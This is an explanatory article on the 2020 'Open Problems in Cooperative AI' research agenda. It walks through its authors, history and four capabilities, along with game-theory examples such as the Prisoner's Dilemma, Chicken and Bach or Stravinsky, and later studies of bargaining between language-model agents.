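# The 2020 "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" agenda

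## What the agenda is and the game theory it uses

Cooperative AI is the part of AI research that studies how machines and people can reach outcomes that leave them jointly better off. Much of its vocabulary comes from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a research agenda that Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues published in December 2020. They asked AI researchers to treat cooperation as a problem in its own right, and described what working on it would involve.

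Eight people wrote the agenda. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The other seven (Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach, Tantum Collins, Kevin McKee, Joel Leibo, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel) worked at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. Larson also held a post at the University of Waterloo in Canada.

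"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" mostly reviews existing research in computer science, economics and political science, explains how it bears on cooperation, and calls for research on the questions still open. It contains no new algorithms or experiments, and its only new data are counts of how often papers in different fields cite work on different kinds of games. The authors describe themselves as immersed in deep learning and reinforcement learning (training an agent by rewarding what it does well), and this background shows in their wish for environments where an agent cannot succeed without cooperative skill and where researchers can measure that skill.

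### How it came about

The first draft of the agenda dates from August 2019. In June 2020 a one-page statement of the idea began to circulate among possible workshop organisers, and it appeared online on 1 September. The workshop took place on 12 December at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, held online that year. The agenda is dated 15 December.

The workshop's nine organisers included Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Sarit Kraus, a longtime researcher on negotiating machines. Graepel and Dafoe opened the day with a half-hour talk under the agenda's title. The event's programme, *Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020), gave equal time to outsiders such as James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist, who contrasted playing a game well with designing the game. The four shorter talks, chosen from submitted papers, dealt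 with agents that help, learn from or work alongside one another. None was about agents whose interests clash, although "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" held that such conflicts were where trust, deception and broken promises would have to be faced.

The September statement's list of necessary capabilities ended with "devising and negotiating suitable bargains and institutions". The last item in the December paper's list is institutions alone, and bargaining is one topic under that heading.

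In May 2021, *Nature* published a short version of the case as a comment. Four of the agenda's eight authors (Dafoe, Bachrach, Larson and Graepel) wrote it with Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had both helped to organise the workshop. They argued that researchers working on other kinds of AI will probably not produce cooperative intelligence as a by-product, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). The claim matters because a dedicated field would have much less to do if ordinary progress in AI also produced cooperative skill.

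### The thesis, and the bet

Dafoe and colleagues argue that AI research up to 2020 had concentrated on making individual agents and algorithms more intelligent. They thought the time was right to work on social intelligence as well, which they define as "the ability of groups to effectively cooperate to solve the problems they face". Under this definition, social intelligence is a property of the group, and agents who are each excellent at getting what they want can still do badly as a group.

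The main examples in "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" are the games that had made the field famous: chess, go, two-player poker and StarCraft II. All are two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one side wins the other loses. Researchers had good reason to start with these games, because they have a clear mathematical definition of best play. But two agents in a zero-sum game have nothing to cooperate about, so training on one cannot teach them to cooperate. According to the paper, the field was already moving towards games with shared goals, such as the card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked, and to a lesser extent towards games of shifting alliances. The paper aimed to speed up this change.

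"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" covers machine translation, auctions, self-driving cars and reputation systems for online shops, all of which already had their own researchers. It defends this breadth by describing a research field as "a bet about where productive conversations lie" rather than a fixed set of topics, and notes that calling biology applied chemistry is not especially meaningful. The paper's own bet is that useful conversations about cooperation were not happening because researchers were scattered and lacked a common problem, a shared theory and vocabulary, and enough occasions to talk across disciplines. The name "Cooperative AI" was chosen to tell newcomers the purpose of the work, which "game theory" and "multi-agent AI" don't do because they describe methods or subject matter.

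This is candid, but it makes the thesis hard to test. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" never states what would count as evidence against it. A fair test would be whether work done under the new name found things that economists, game theorists and machine-learning researchers would have missed on their own, but nobody could have run that test in 2020.

Computer scientists had been simulating and building groups of interacting agents since the 1970s. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" acknowledges this history and credits Kraus (1997), in *Negotiation and cooperation in multi-agent environments*, with an early case for studying mixed motives, where the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. "Mixed motives" is the agenda's term. Kraus distinguished "cooperative" agents, which work towards the same goal, from "self-motivated" ones, which pursue their own benefit, and argued mainly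 that people who build either kind should borrow methods from game theory, physics, operations research and the social sciences.

### Four capabilities, seen from a car

Dafoe and colleagues divide the capabilities needed for cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They introduce all four with the example of a self-driving car in traffic.

Understanding means grasping what other agents believe, want and can do. A self-driving car, for example, has to work out whether a pedestrian walking fast with their eyes on a phone has noticed it, and whether a driver drifting across the road is trying to cross several lanes quickly.

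Communication, the exchange of information, requires a shared language and some way of dealing with mistrust. When a police officer waves at an intersection, a self-driving car needs to recognise that the wave means "go through". The car may also need to tell others about debris on the road, and the cars behind it may run another company's software.

Commitment is the ability to make a promise that others have reason to believe. Suppose car A needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic, and car B will open a gap only if A keeps moving through B's lane. B may still refuse even if both cars understand the situation perfectly and can exchange messages, because nothing forces A to keep its promise once the gap is open.

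Institutions are the rules and conventions that structure how everyone interacts. One example is congestion pricing, which charges drivers for using crowded roads. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" asks whether AI could help set the charge that does people the most good. It also asks whether a navigation app could route a whole population of drivers so that all of them do at least as well as when each picks a route alone, and every driver still has a reason to follow its directions. This requires coordinating many cars, so no single car could achieve it, however well designed.

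A companion example, preparation for pandemics, shows the stakes. COVID-19 had killed millions of people and done damage that the paper puts in the tens of trillions of dollars, and governments still struggled to share data about outbreaks or to keep promises about medical supplies once a crisis began. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" concedes that such problems will not be the field's first concern. The argument relies more on the car example because engineers could build and test most of what that example requires, while the obstacles to pandemic agreements include what the paper calls "difficult political realities".

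### Reading a payoff table

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which what each party gets depends on what the others do. A small table can introduce the terms the agenda relies on, using an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, but each would prefer the other's. Both would rather have two caps than one, and one than none. Each must choose whether to give their cap away or keep it, without knowing what the other will choose. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2.

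| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players are Bill and Rose. Textbooks often call the two players Row and Column, after their places in the table. A strategy is a player's complete plan for the game, here either "give" or "keep". Reinforcement learning researchers usually call this a "policy", and "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" uses the two terms more or less interchangeably. The numbers in the table are payoffs, with Bill's listed first. A payoff measures how much a player values an outcome, whether for selfish reasons or not. If Bill enjoyed Rose having two caps, his payoffs would be different, and so would the game.

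If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If Rose keeps, he gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping is better for him whatever she does, so game theorists say that it dominates giving. The same reasoning holds for Rose, so both keep their caps and each ends up with 1.

That outcome is an equilibrium (or Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash), meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If only Bill switched to giving, his payoff would fall from 1 to 0. The other three outcomes are not equilibria. If the two exchange caps, either could go from 2 to 3 by keeping their own. If one gives and the other keeps, the giver could go from 0 to 1 by keeping too. This game therefore has exactly one equilibrium. Some other games have several, and the players must then also settle on the same one.

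Both players would still prefer to have exchanged caps. Going from 1 each to 2 each is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no such improvement is possible, and the Pareto optimal outcomes make up the Pareto frontier. The idea is attractive because nobody has to weigh Bill's satisfaction against Rose's, but it reveals little about fairness. The cell in which Bill ends up with both caps is also Pareto optimal, since any change that helps Rose makes him worse off. The equilibrium is the only one of the four cells that is not on the frontier.

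Neither player has made a mistake here. Bill would keep his cap even if he were smarter, which is why "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" argues that smarter individuals are unlikely to be enough for cooperation.

An equilibrium is stable, but people may not play it. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this structure a hundred times in a row, and the players did not stick to the equilibrium. Nash, who commented on a draft of the report, replied that this showed nothing about a game played only once (a one-shot game). In a repeated game, players can reward or punish each other for earlier moves, which changes what is sensible to do. Nash added that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this remark anticipated the later literature on bounded rationality,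 the study of how agents with limited powers of reasoning make decisions.

Dafoe and colleagues wanted the research to begin early because an equilibrium can be both stable and bad. Cooperation depends heavily on vocabularies, protocols and precedents left by earlier participants. Once many AI systems have adapted to one another's habits, a poor arrangement may persist because no single system, or its owner, gains by changing first. The worry is reasonable, although "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" gives no example of AI systems getting stuck in this way.

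The agenda's account of the four capabilities rests on four games, each with two players and two strategies. In the one-sided assurance game, one player would gladly go along with the other but may not know what the other wants. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone does worst. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure as the exchange of caps. In the story behind its name, a prosecutor questions two suspects separately. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both stayed silent than if they both confessed. Game theorists label staying silent C, for "cooperate", and confessing D, for "defect".

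## What the agenda means by cooperation, and between whom

Dafoe and colleagues describe problems of cooperation as cases in which agents could improve their joint welfare "but are not easily able to do so". They come closest to a definition in a footnote, where agents count as cooperating when they take a set of actions that benefits all of them and could have ended up with a worse result. If no worse result was possible, the agents had no opportunity to cooperate.

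A change can increase "joint welfare", if it means total welfare, and still fail the footnote's standard. In the exchange of caps, suppose Bill and Rose have both kept their caps, for a payoff of 1 each, and Bill then ends up with both. The total rises from 2 to 3, but the change fails the footnote's standard because Rose drops from 1 to 0. A looser standard, Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, would accept it because Bill gains 2 and could give Rose more than the 1 she lost, even if he never does. Dafoe and colleagues mention this standard but mostly reason in terms of Pareto improvements.

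### Hard cases

Suppose three firms agree to keep their prices high. Each earns more than it would under competition, and any of them could have broken the agreement by undercutting the others. Under the footnote's definition, this is cooperation among the firms. Their customers lose, so the agreement would not be a Pareto improvement if the group included them. The definition doesn't specify who belongs in the group, so whoever applies it has to choose. Dafoe and colleagues put "cooperation" in quotation marks when they list price-fixing among the practices that societies forbid, but their definition gives no reason to do so.

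Another of their examples is students sharing answers in an exam, which Dafoe used again in a February 2025 interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. If each student knows half the answers, both gain by sharing, so this is clearly cooperation. If one student knows everything, she gains nothing by sharing her answers and risks punishment. Her help is then a gift, which fails the test unless she gets something in return or cares about her friend's mark. If she does care, her payoffs should already include that.

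Accidental benefits are harder to classify. Suppose two drivers who have never met pick different roads by chance, and both get home sooner than if they had taken the same one. Both benefited and both could have done worse, so under a literal reading of the footnote they cooperated. The footnote doesn't require that their choices affect each other, so two strangers in different cities who each choose a good lunch would also qualify.

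Elsewhere Dafoe and colleagues write of agents who "seek" joint gains, which would exclude luck. But they had a reason not to require intention. They count behaviour as showing understanding if evolution or trial and error has adapted it to what others do, and many learning programs, if they cooperate at all, do so in this way. A workable reading is that the drivers cooperate once they keep to different roads because doing so benefits them, since choosing different roads by luck one evening doesn't show whether they could do it again.

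### Skill and niceness

Cooperative competence is skill at finding and securing joint gains. In the 80,000 Hours interview, host Rob Wiblin remarked that the language models he used already seemed cooperative and nice. Dafoe replied that niceness is a disposition, and that research on cooperative AI is about skill. He said an AI system that bargains for him should be "a faithful delegate to the interests of the principal", the person it acts for. Other people will want the same from their systems, so he did not expect such systems to be especially generous. He wanted to know whether two faithful delegates could find a deal that benefits both principals, and how close that deal would be to the Pareto frontier.

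A made-up sale shows the difference between being generous and raising the joint gain. A seller would accept 80 for a machine and a buyer would pay 100, so a sale creates a gain of 20 to divide. If the seller's delegate immediately offers the machine at 80, it is generous to the buyer at the seller's expense, but the joint gain is still 20. Now suppose the buyer would pay 15 more for early delivery, which would cost the seller 5. A delegate that discovers this and arranges it can raise the joint gain to 30 while still bargaining hard over the price.

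*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares people, agents built on the language model GPT-4o and purpose-built statistical agents in the same bargaining game. The statistical agents captured the most surplus, and the GPT-4o agents could match the people. The paper's more useful point here is that comparing final results can hide whether an agent concedes too readily, which invites exploitation, or demands too much, which risks rejection.

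Dispositions still matter, even to someone who cares only about faithful delegation, because a vengeful delegate may wreck a deal that its principal wanted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats dispositions separately from capabilities and suggests that developers try to reduce traits such as vengefulness and a bias towards zero-sum thinking.

Researchers who watch an AI system cooperate can't immediately tell which of the two they are seeing. To test agents that cooperate with copies of themselves, *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) proposes giving the copy a reward opposed to the agent's own. An agent that cares about its group should go on cooperating, while one that cooperated only because copies share its goals should stop. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) instead uses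 scenarios in which an agent reaches its own goal only by finding mutual gains, and pairs it with partners that are naively altruistic, stubborn or willing to cooperate only if it does, so being nice to everyone is not enough.

The distinction also matters for the *Nature* comment's claim that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to come as a by-product of other AI research. By 2025 Dafoe expected almost any programme of AI development to produce some cooperative skill, and defended early investment as a way to get more of it sooner. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining over supply contracts, supports that expectation. More capable language models realised more of the available surplus and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

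### From common interest to conflict

The skill a situation demands depends on how far the agents want the same things. Dafoe and colleagues place situations on a range from pure common interest to pure conflict. Under pure common interest, whatever raises one agent's payoff raises the others' too, as in Hanabi, where the players win or lose together. Under pure conflict, one agent's gain always goes with another's loss, as in chess. Everything in between, including the game of Chicken, has mixed motives.

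Cooperation is impossible only in pure conflict, and pure conflict is almost impossible among three players. If A's gains are always losses for both B and C, then B and C gain and lose together, so they have a reason to team up against A. Even two players with opposed preferences can cooperate if those preferences differ in strength and the players can make payments. If an outcome is worth 10 more to one player and leaves the other only 1 worse off, the first can pay the second to accept it.

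In *Classification by decomposition* (2021), Böörs, Wängberg, Everitt and Hutter quantify this mixture by splitting any symmetric two-player, two-strategy game into a part in which the players' payoffs are identical and a part in which they sum to zero. In the exchange of caps, the shared part is the average payoff, which is 2 if both give, 1.5 if only one gives and 1 if neither does. The zero-sum part is a transfer of 1.5 from the giver to the keeper if only one gives, and nothing otherwise. Whatever Rose does, Bill loses 0.5 in the shared part by keeping his cap and gains 1.5 in the zero-sum part. If the transfer were smaller than 0.5, both would give, and there would be no dilemma.

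### Did AI research neglect the middle?

Dafoe and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that it did. The first is a count of possible games, meant to show how rare pure conflict is. It uses David Robinson and David Goforth's classification of games in which two players have two strategies each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst without ties. Each player has 24 possible rankings, which gives 576 combinations. Swapping the rows or the columns of a game's table changes only its layout, so every game appears four times, leaving 144 distinct games.

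Dafoe and colleagues report that the overwhelming majority of the 144 games contain some common interest. The exact figures can be worked out from the players' rankings. For each of the 24 rankings one player might have, exactly one ranking for the other player matches it and exactly one reverses it. So 6 of the games are pure common interest, 6 are pure conflict and 132 are mixed.

That is a fact about payoff tables, and nobody knows how often each one occurs in real life. Dafoe and colleagues say only that they "believe" pure conflict is rare in the real world. Mixed-motive games also don't always pose a problem. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) uses a shorter list of 78 games, which treats two games as the same if they differ only by swapping the players, and in 21 of them both players have the same favourite outcome. *TMGBench* (2024), a test of language models built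 on the full 144, counts 108 games with a single equilibrium, 18 with two and 18 with none unless the players randomise. The players therefore face a choice between equilibria in only one game in eight, although a single equilibrium can be a bad one, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Rankings also discard how much is at stake, and the ban on ties is restrictive, as *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) points out. The ban excludes two of the four games that Dafoe and colleagues use to explain their framework. In their Stag Hunt, a hunter who goes after hare gets the same payoff whatever the other hunter does, and their one-sided assurance game also has ties.

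The other evidence comes from citations. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers about multi-agent situations into common interest, mixed motives and conflict, then looked at which of these papers each field cited. Papers on conflict received around 10 to 15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers.

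The gap between fields is large, but the method is crude, and "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" calls it a rough proxy. Keyword counts don't distinguish a paper on beating a chess champion from one on teaching chess to a beginner, and they miss any field that describes its games in other words. Citations also show what researchers noticed, which may not be what they worked on. Most importantly, at least 85% of machine learning's multi-agent citations fall outside conflict games, so the figures show that the field leaned towards conflict more than its neighbours did, not that it neglected everything else. Economics' 2% is only a comparison, since nobody has shown what the right share would be.

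Work on conflict games can also be useful in other settings. Researchers developed counterfactual regret minimisation for poker, and others later used it in mixed-motive settings. The method learns from the moves a player might have made. The balance between conflict games and other games has since shifted in at least some research. *VS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, includes cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive games.

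### Why two-player zero-sum games were easier

In a two-player zero-sum game, best play means choosing the strategy whose worst result is as good as possible, which game theorists call the minimax solution. Let $a_{ij}$ be Row's payoff when Row plays $i$ and Column plays $j$, and let $x_i$ be the probability with which Row plays $i$. Row's problem is then

$$\max_{x,\,v}\; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i a_{ij} \ge v \;\text{ for every } j, \qquad \sum_i x_i = 1, \quad x_i \ge 0.$$

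Row chooses the probabilities that guarantee the highest average payoff $v$ against anything Column might do. This is a linear program, which computers can solve in time that grows only moderately with the size of the table. In rock-paper-scissors, Row plays each move a third of the time, which guarantees an average payoff of zero.

In a two-player zero-sum game, it makes sense to plan for the worst the opponent can do, because whatever helps one player harms the other. In most other settings, this would be too pessimistic. The players' opposed interests are also why the minimax solution is an equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, they all have the same value and are interchangeable, so the two players can follow different ones without either doing worse. A program that finds its half of an equilibrium by playing against itself is therefore guaranteed an expected payoff of at least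 that value against any opponent.

None of this holds in mixed-motive games. Chicken has one equilibrium in which the first driver goes straight and the second swerves, and another in which the roles are reversed. If each driver follows the equilibrium they prefer, they crash. Similarly, an agent that plays perfectly with itself may have learned a convention that its next partner doesn't share.

### Who cooperates with whom

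The *Nature* comment names three targets for research. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, lists them in his *Alignment Newsletter* summary as cooperation between AI systems, between AI systems and humans, and between humans with help from AI. His examples are Hanabi and the alliance game Diplomacy for AI systems together, assistance games for AI with humans, and machine translation for humans helped by AI. In an assistance game, a machine has to work out what a person wants while helping them.

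Machines can exchange far more information than people can and react faster to one another, and they may behave more like the rational agents of game theory. They may also invent signals that people can't read, or cooperate well only with partners whose behavior falls within a narrow range. Dafoe added in the 80,000 Hours interview that people can guess what others want because they share a biology and much of a culture. An AI system might have much stranger goals, or accept all-or-nothing gambles that almost no human would take.

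A machine that works with people has to cope with their habits. Dafoe and colleagues point to self-driving cars that did well among other self-driving cars but struggled with assertive human drivers, who may only inch forward at an intersection. These habits vary between children and adults and between societies. When AI only helps people cooperate with one another, it may not be a player itself, but early studies suggested that its presence can change how the group behaves. Research on this needs social psychology and economics at least as much as better algorithms.

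The three targets overlap in practice. Two people whose AI assistants negotiate for them fall under all three, and Dafoe and colleagues expected machines to do more and more of the cooperating in such cases. Shah thought that AI systems cooperating with each other or with people were almost special cases of AI helping others to cooperate, and he was most hopeful about that broad category. He doubted that multi-agent reinforcement learning, which the comment promoted for cooperation between machines, was clearly the best method. He suggested training a large language model and then adjusting it with human judgments. Much of the later research on machine bargaining has used language models.

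Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish two perspectives, whoever the cooperators are. A researcher taking the individual perspective tries to help one agent achieve its goals among other agents, usually by improving its skills. A researcher taking the planner's perspective tries to raise the welfare of a whole population, usually by changing rules or institutions. The two perspectives call for different methods. Someone improving a car's ability to merge studies how nearby drivers will respond, while someone setting a congestion charge studies where overall traffic will settle, which is closer to a problem in statistical physics.

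Taking either perspective, the planner's or the individual's, requires some of the other. A planner who doesn't understand the drivers will set the wrong charge, and a skilled individual may have to see what would help the group before proposing a deal. Dafoe and colleagues cite Dag Hammarskjöld, the United Nations secretary-general, who argued that everyone in international relations should "speak for the world". To raise "social welfare", the planner also has the difficult task of deciding how one person's gain compares with another's.

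### Which improvement?

Dafoe and colleagues write that, for a given situation and set of agents, the problem of helping the agents improve their joint welfare is "relatively well defined and unambiguous". This holds when everyone is stuck at a bad outcome and only one better outcome is available, but it is doubtful when there are several better outcomes and the parties disagree about which to choose.

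*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny et al., 2021), which Dafoe co-wrote, defines a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the parties have conflicting preferences. Its main example is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to go to a concert together but have different tastes.

| | Column: Bach | Column: Stravinsky |
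|---|---|---|
| **Row: Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Going together to either concert is an equilibrium, and both outcomes are Pareto optimal. To choose between them, the pair need a welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are for everyone. The utilitarian rule adds the payoffs. The egalitarian rule uses only the payoff of whoever is worse off. The Nash rule multiplies together each party's gain over the payoff without agreement, which is zero here.

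| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 4, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A fair coin decides | 3, 1.5 (average) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Each rule ranks a different row first. Adding payoffs also requires a common unit, which the game does not define. If Column's payoffs were tripled, the sums would be 7 for Bach and 8 for Stravinsky, so the utilitarian rule would switch from Bach to Stravinsky, while the Nash rule would still select the coin. Stastny and colleagues compare four well-known rules on five properties that theorists have considered desirable, and every rule lacks at least one.

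The disagreement has limits. If the payoffs were 3, 2 for Bach and 2, 3 for Stravinsky, tossing a fair coin would satisfy every impartial rule, meaning one that ignores who is who. And between equilibria paying 15, 10 and 1, 11, no impartial rule would choose the one with 1, 11, even though it is Pareto optimal. So the agenda's claim is right about whether a given change is a Pareto improvement, and impartiality also rules out some Pareto-optimal outcomes. In lopsided games, a dispute about fairness remains, and getting better at finding the Pareto frontier does not settle it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the same point in reinforcement learning terms, arguing that choosing between bargaining solutions means choosing an axiom, which better optimisation cannot settle.

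### Agents that disagree about fairness

Stastny and colleagues then tested what happens when separately trained agents meet in four games. Two of them, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, have one obvious way to cooperate. The other two are a repeated version of the lopsided concert game and a new coin game with the same kind of conflict. In the new game, the players' combined payoff is highest if they always pick up shared coins together, but one player benefits more. A fairer arrangement lets the other player sometimes take a coin alone.

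Some agents learned with a method called LOLA, which accounts for how the other player's learning will respond. Others used a form of tit-for-tat, aiming for the best outcome under a chosen welfare function and punishing a partner that seemed to be cheating. The researchers compared self-play, in which agents trained together played each other, with cross-play between agents trained separately. A score of 0 meant that cooperation had broken down, and 1 meant the best possible result under one of the welfare functions.

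In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents typically still cooperated in cross-play. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse with partners they hadn't trained with who used the same welfare function, and much worse with those who used a different one. Agents did worse in the new coin game partly because the tit-for-tat agents mistook some of their partner's attempts at fairness for cheating and punished them.

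The proposed remedy was an agent that accepts more than one welfare function as a norm. When it notices that its partner is following a different one on its list, it picks again from the list, and it punishes only behavior that fits none of them. These are the cross-play scores in the new coin game, where "fairer" stands for a welfare function that sums payoffs and subtracts a penalty for inequality.

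| | Second agent: utilitarian | Second agent: fairer | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First agent: fairer** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First agent: either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Flexibility clearly helps. Making only one member of the worst pairing flexible raises its score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91. Surprisingly, a utilitarian first agent and a fairer second agent fail almost completely, while the reverse pairing scores 0.92. This is probably because each agent in the reverse pairing follows the norm that favours its partner, so they have nothing to fight over. If so, the damage came from agents whose principles happened to suit their own interests, and differing principles alone did little harm.

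The experiments were small, and every agent knew its partner's payoffs exactly, an advantage real negotiators rarely have. The researchers also discarded some training runs, including runs in the concert game in which agents trained as utilitarians settled on the egalitarian outcome. With LOLA, almost all the agents in the new coin game turned out roughly egalitarian, so pairing agents meant to have different norms caused few additional failures. The strongest evidence in that game therefore comes from agents whose norms the researchers specified by hand.

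Flexibility also has a drawback, since a partner can exploit it. An agent that accepts either norm will always follow the preferred norm of a partner that accepts only one. With the payoffs of the concert game, the two principals face this choice when they decide how flexible to make their agents, if we ignore the rounds lost while the agents find a common norm.

| | Column: flexible | Column: insists on Stravinsky |
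|---|---|---|
| **Row: flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Row: insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken, in which each principal does best by insisting while the other gives way, and both get nothing if both insist. The principals now disagree about how to design their agents rather than about the concert, and one of them still has to yield.

*From Chats to Markets* (2026) later found a related problem in language models, which negotiated as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks. They reached agreement easily, but Claude, which did best, came within a narrow margin of the Pareto frontier only 21.2% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 14.5% of the time. The rates fell to 8.5% and 8.1% when deals also had to divide the gain reasonably evenly, which on the frontier means that neither side takes more than about 72%. Claude's lead almost disappeared because many of its efficient deals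 were lopsided, so a model can evidently be better at creating joint gains without being better at dividing them.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tested the effect of lopsidedness by varying how much more one language-model agent valued a good than another did, in a game where their combined actions set the price. While the gap was small, the agents behaved alike, and one of them held back from the move with the highest short-term payoff. Beyond a certain gap, they switched abruptly to selfish play. They also became erratic when they could see only the total of everyone's actions, although that total was enough to work out their payoffs. Their restraint seems to have depended on seeing what each of the others did and on the others being in roughly the same position.

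## Understanding and communication

Understanding is the first of the four capabilities. Dafoe and colleagues say that an agent understands when it adequately takes into account the consequences of its actions, the future behavior of other agents, or the beliefs and preferences behind that behavior. The agent can do this through habits learned by trial and error, without making explicit predictions. The definition has no threshold for "adequately", so researchers usually test understanding by pairing an agent with partners it has never met.

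### What there is to understand

An agent acting alone needs to understand only the consequences of its own actions. Other agents make even this harder, because they may know things it doesn't. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of an investor and an entrepreneur who are each too unsure to start a business based on what they know alone. By pooling their information, they could find out whether the venture would be profitable for both. If they can't talk, each has to guess what the other knows from the other's actions.

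Cooperation lasts only if each side can roughly predict how the other would respond to a breach. Tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, has such predictions built in. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Opening with cooperation may bring cooperation in return, retaliating against defection discourages it, and forgiving a player who returns to cooperation lets the pair recover from a mistake. The strategy is also simple enough for others to recognise.

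Players need less understanding to maintain cooperation than to establish it. Those who already cooperate can rely on experience, while those who don't must imagine an arrangement they have never seen or find it by chance. A sports team learns to cooperate through long practice, which teammates can shorten by training in each other's roles. Reasoning allows larger changes at once, but it relies on a model of the other players that may be wrong.

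An agent that knew another's whole strategy would, in principle, need to know nothing else about it, but nobody can observe a whole strategy because it covers every situation that could arise, and most never do. The other agent may also have reasons to hide its strategy. It often helps to learn what the other agent wants. The agenda illustrates this with a one-sided assurance game in which two researchers, Row and Column, must each choose between problem C and problem D. Column prefers C and would like Row to work on it too. Row is happy with either problem as long as they work on it together.

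| | Column: C | Column: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row: D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Let $p$ be the probability, in Row's opinion, that Column will choose C. Row expects $p - 0.1(1-p)$ from choosing C and $1-p$ from choosing D, so C is better when

$$p - 0.1(1-p) > 1-p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{11}{21} \approx 0.52.$$

If Row knows nothing about Column and assumes Column is equally likely to choose C or D, Row chooses D. Column chooses C, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5, when each could have had 1. If Row knows Column's preferences, Row doesn't have to guess. Column does better by choosing C whatever Row does, getting 1 instead of 0 if Row chooses C and 0.5 instead of 0 if Row chooses D. Column will therefore choose C, so Row should choose C too.

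Real preferences are harder to find out because people can't always state what they want, may not fully know it, and may misreport it when interests conflict. Alignment researchers work on the same problem when they try to teach machines what people want.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Column's choice may also depend on what Column expects Row to do, which may depend in turn on what Column thinks Row believes about Column. Dafoe and colleagues call these recursive beliefs and cite evidence that people can follow at least seven levels of recursion. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the wider ability to work out what others believe, want and intend.

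A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Many definitions require infinitely many levels, which Dafoe and colleagues think is too strict for humans. Two or three levels may be enough in practice, and people can use shortcuts such as eye contact to establish common knowledge. Common knowledge supports money, which people accept because they expect others to accept it, and revolutions, which few people will join unless they expect others to.

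More understanding can also undo cooperation. The agenda's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma that two players repeat a fixed number of times. Suppose there are three rounds. A player who knows that round 3 is the last defects in it, because no later rounds can be affected. In round 2, a player who knows that the other knows this expects defection in round 3 whatever happens, and so defects in round 2 as well. For the argument to reach round 1, each player must also know that the other knows that they know the length of the game.

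Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. Players with all three levels of knowledge defect from the start. With only two levels, a player in round 1 can't rule out that the other will reward cooperation in round 2, so the pair may cooperate for a while. In general, the argument needs as many levels of knowledge as there are rounds.

The warning is sound, but it applies only when both players know the end date and follow the argument to its conclusion. The two players in Flood and Dresher's hundred-round game knew when it would end, and they still didn't defect in every round.

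### Saying "stag"

In the Stag Hunt, both players can know the payoffs perfectly and still fail. The agenda uses these numbers:

| | Column: stag | Column: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Row: hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

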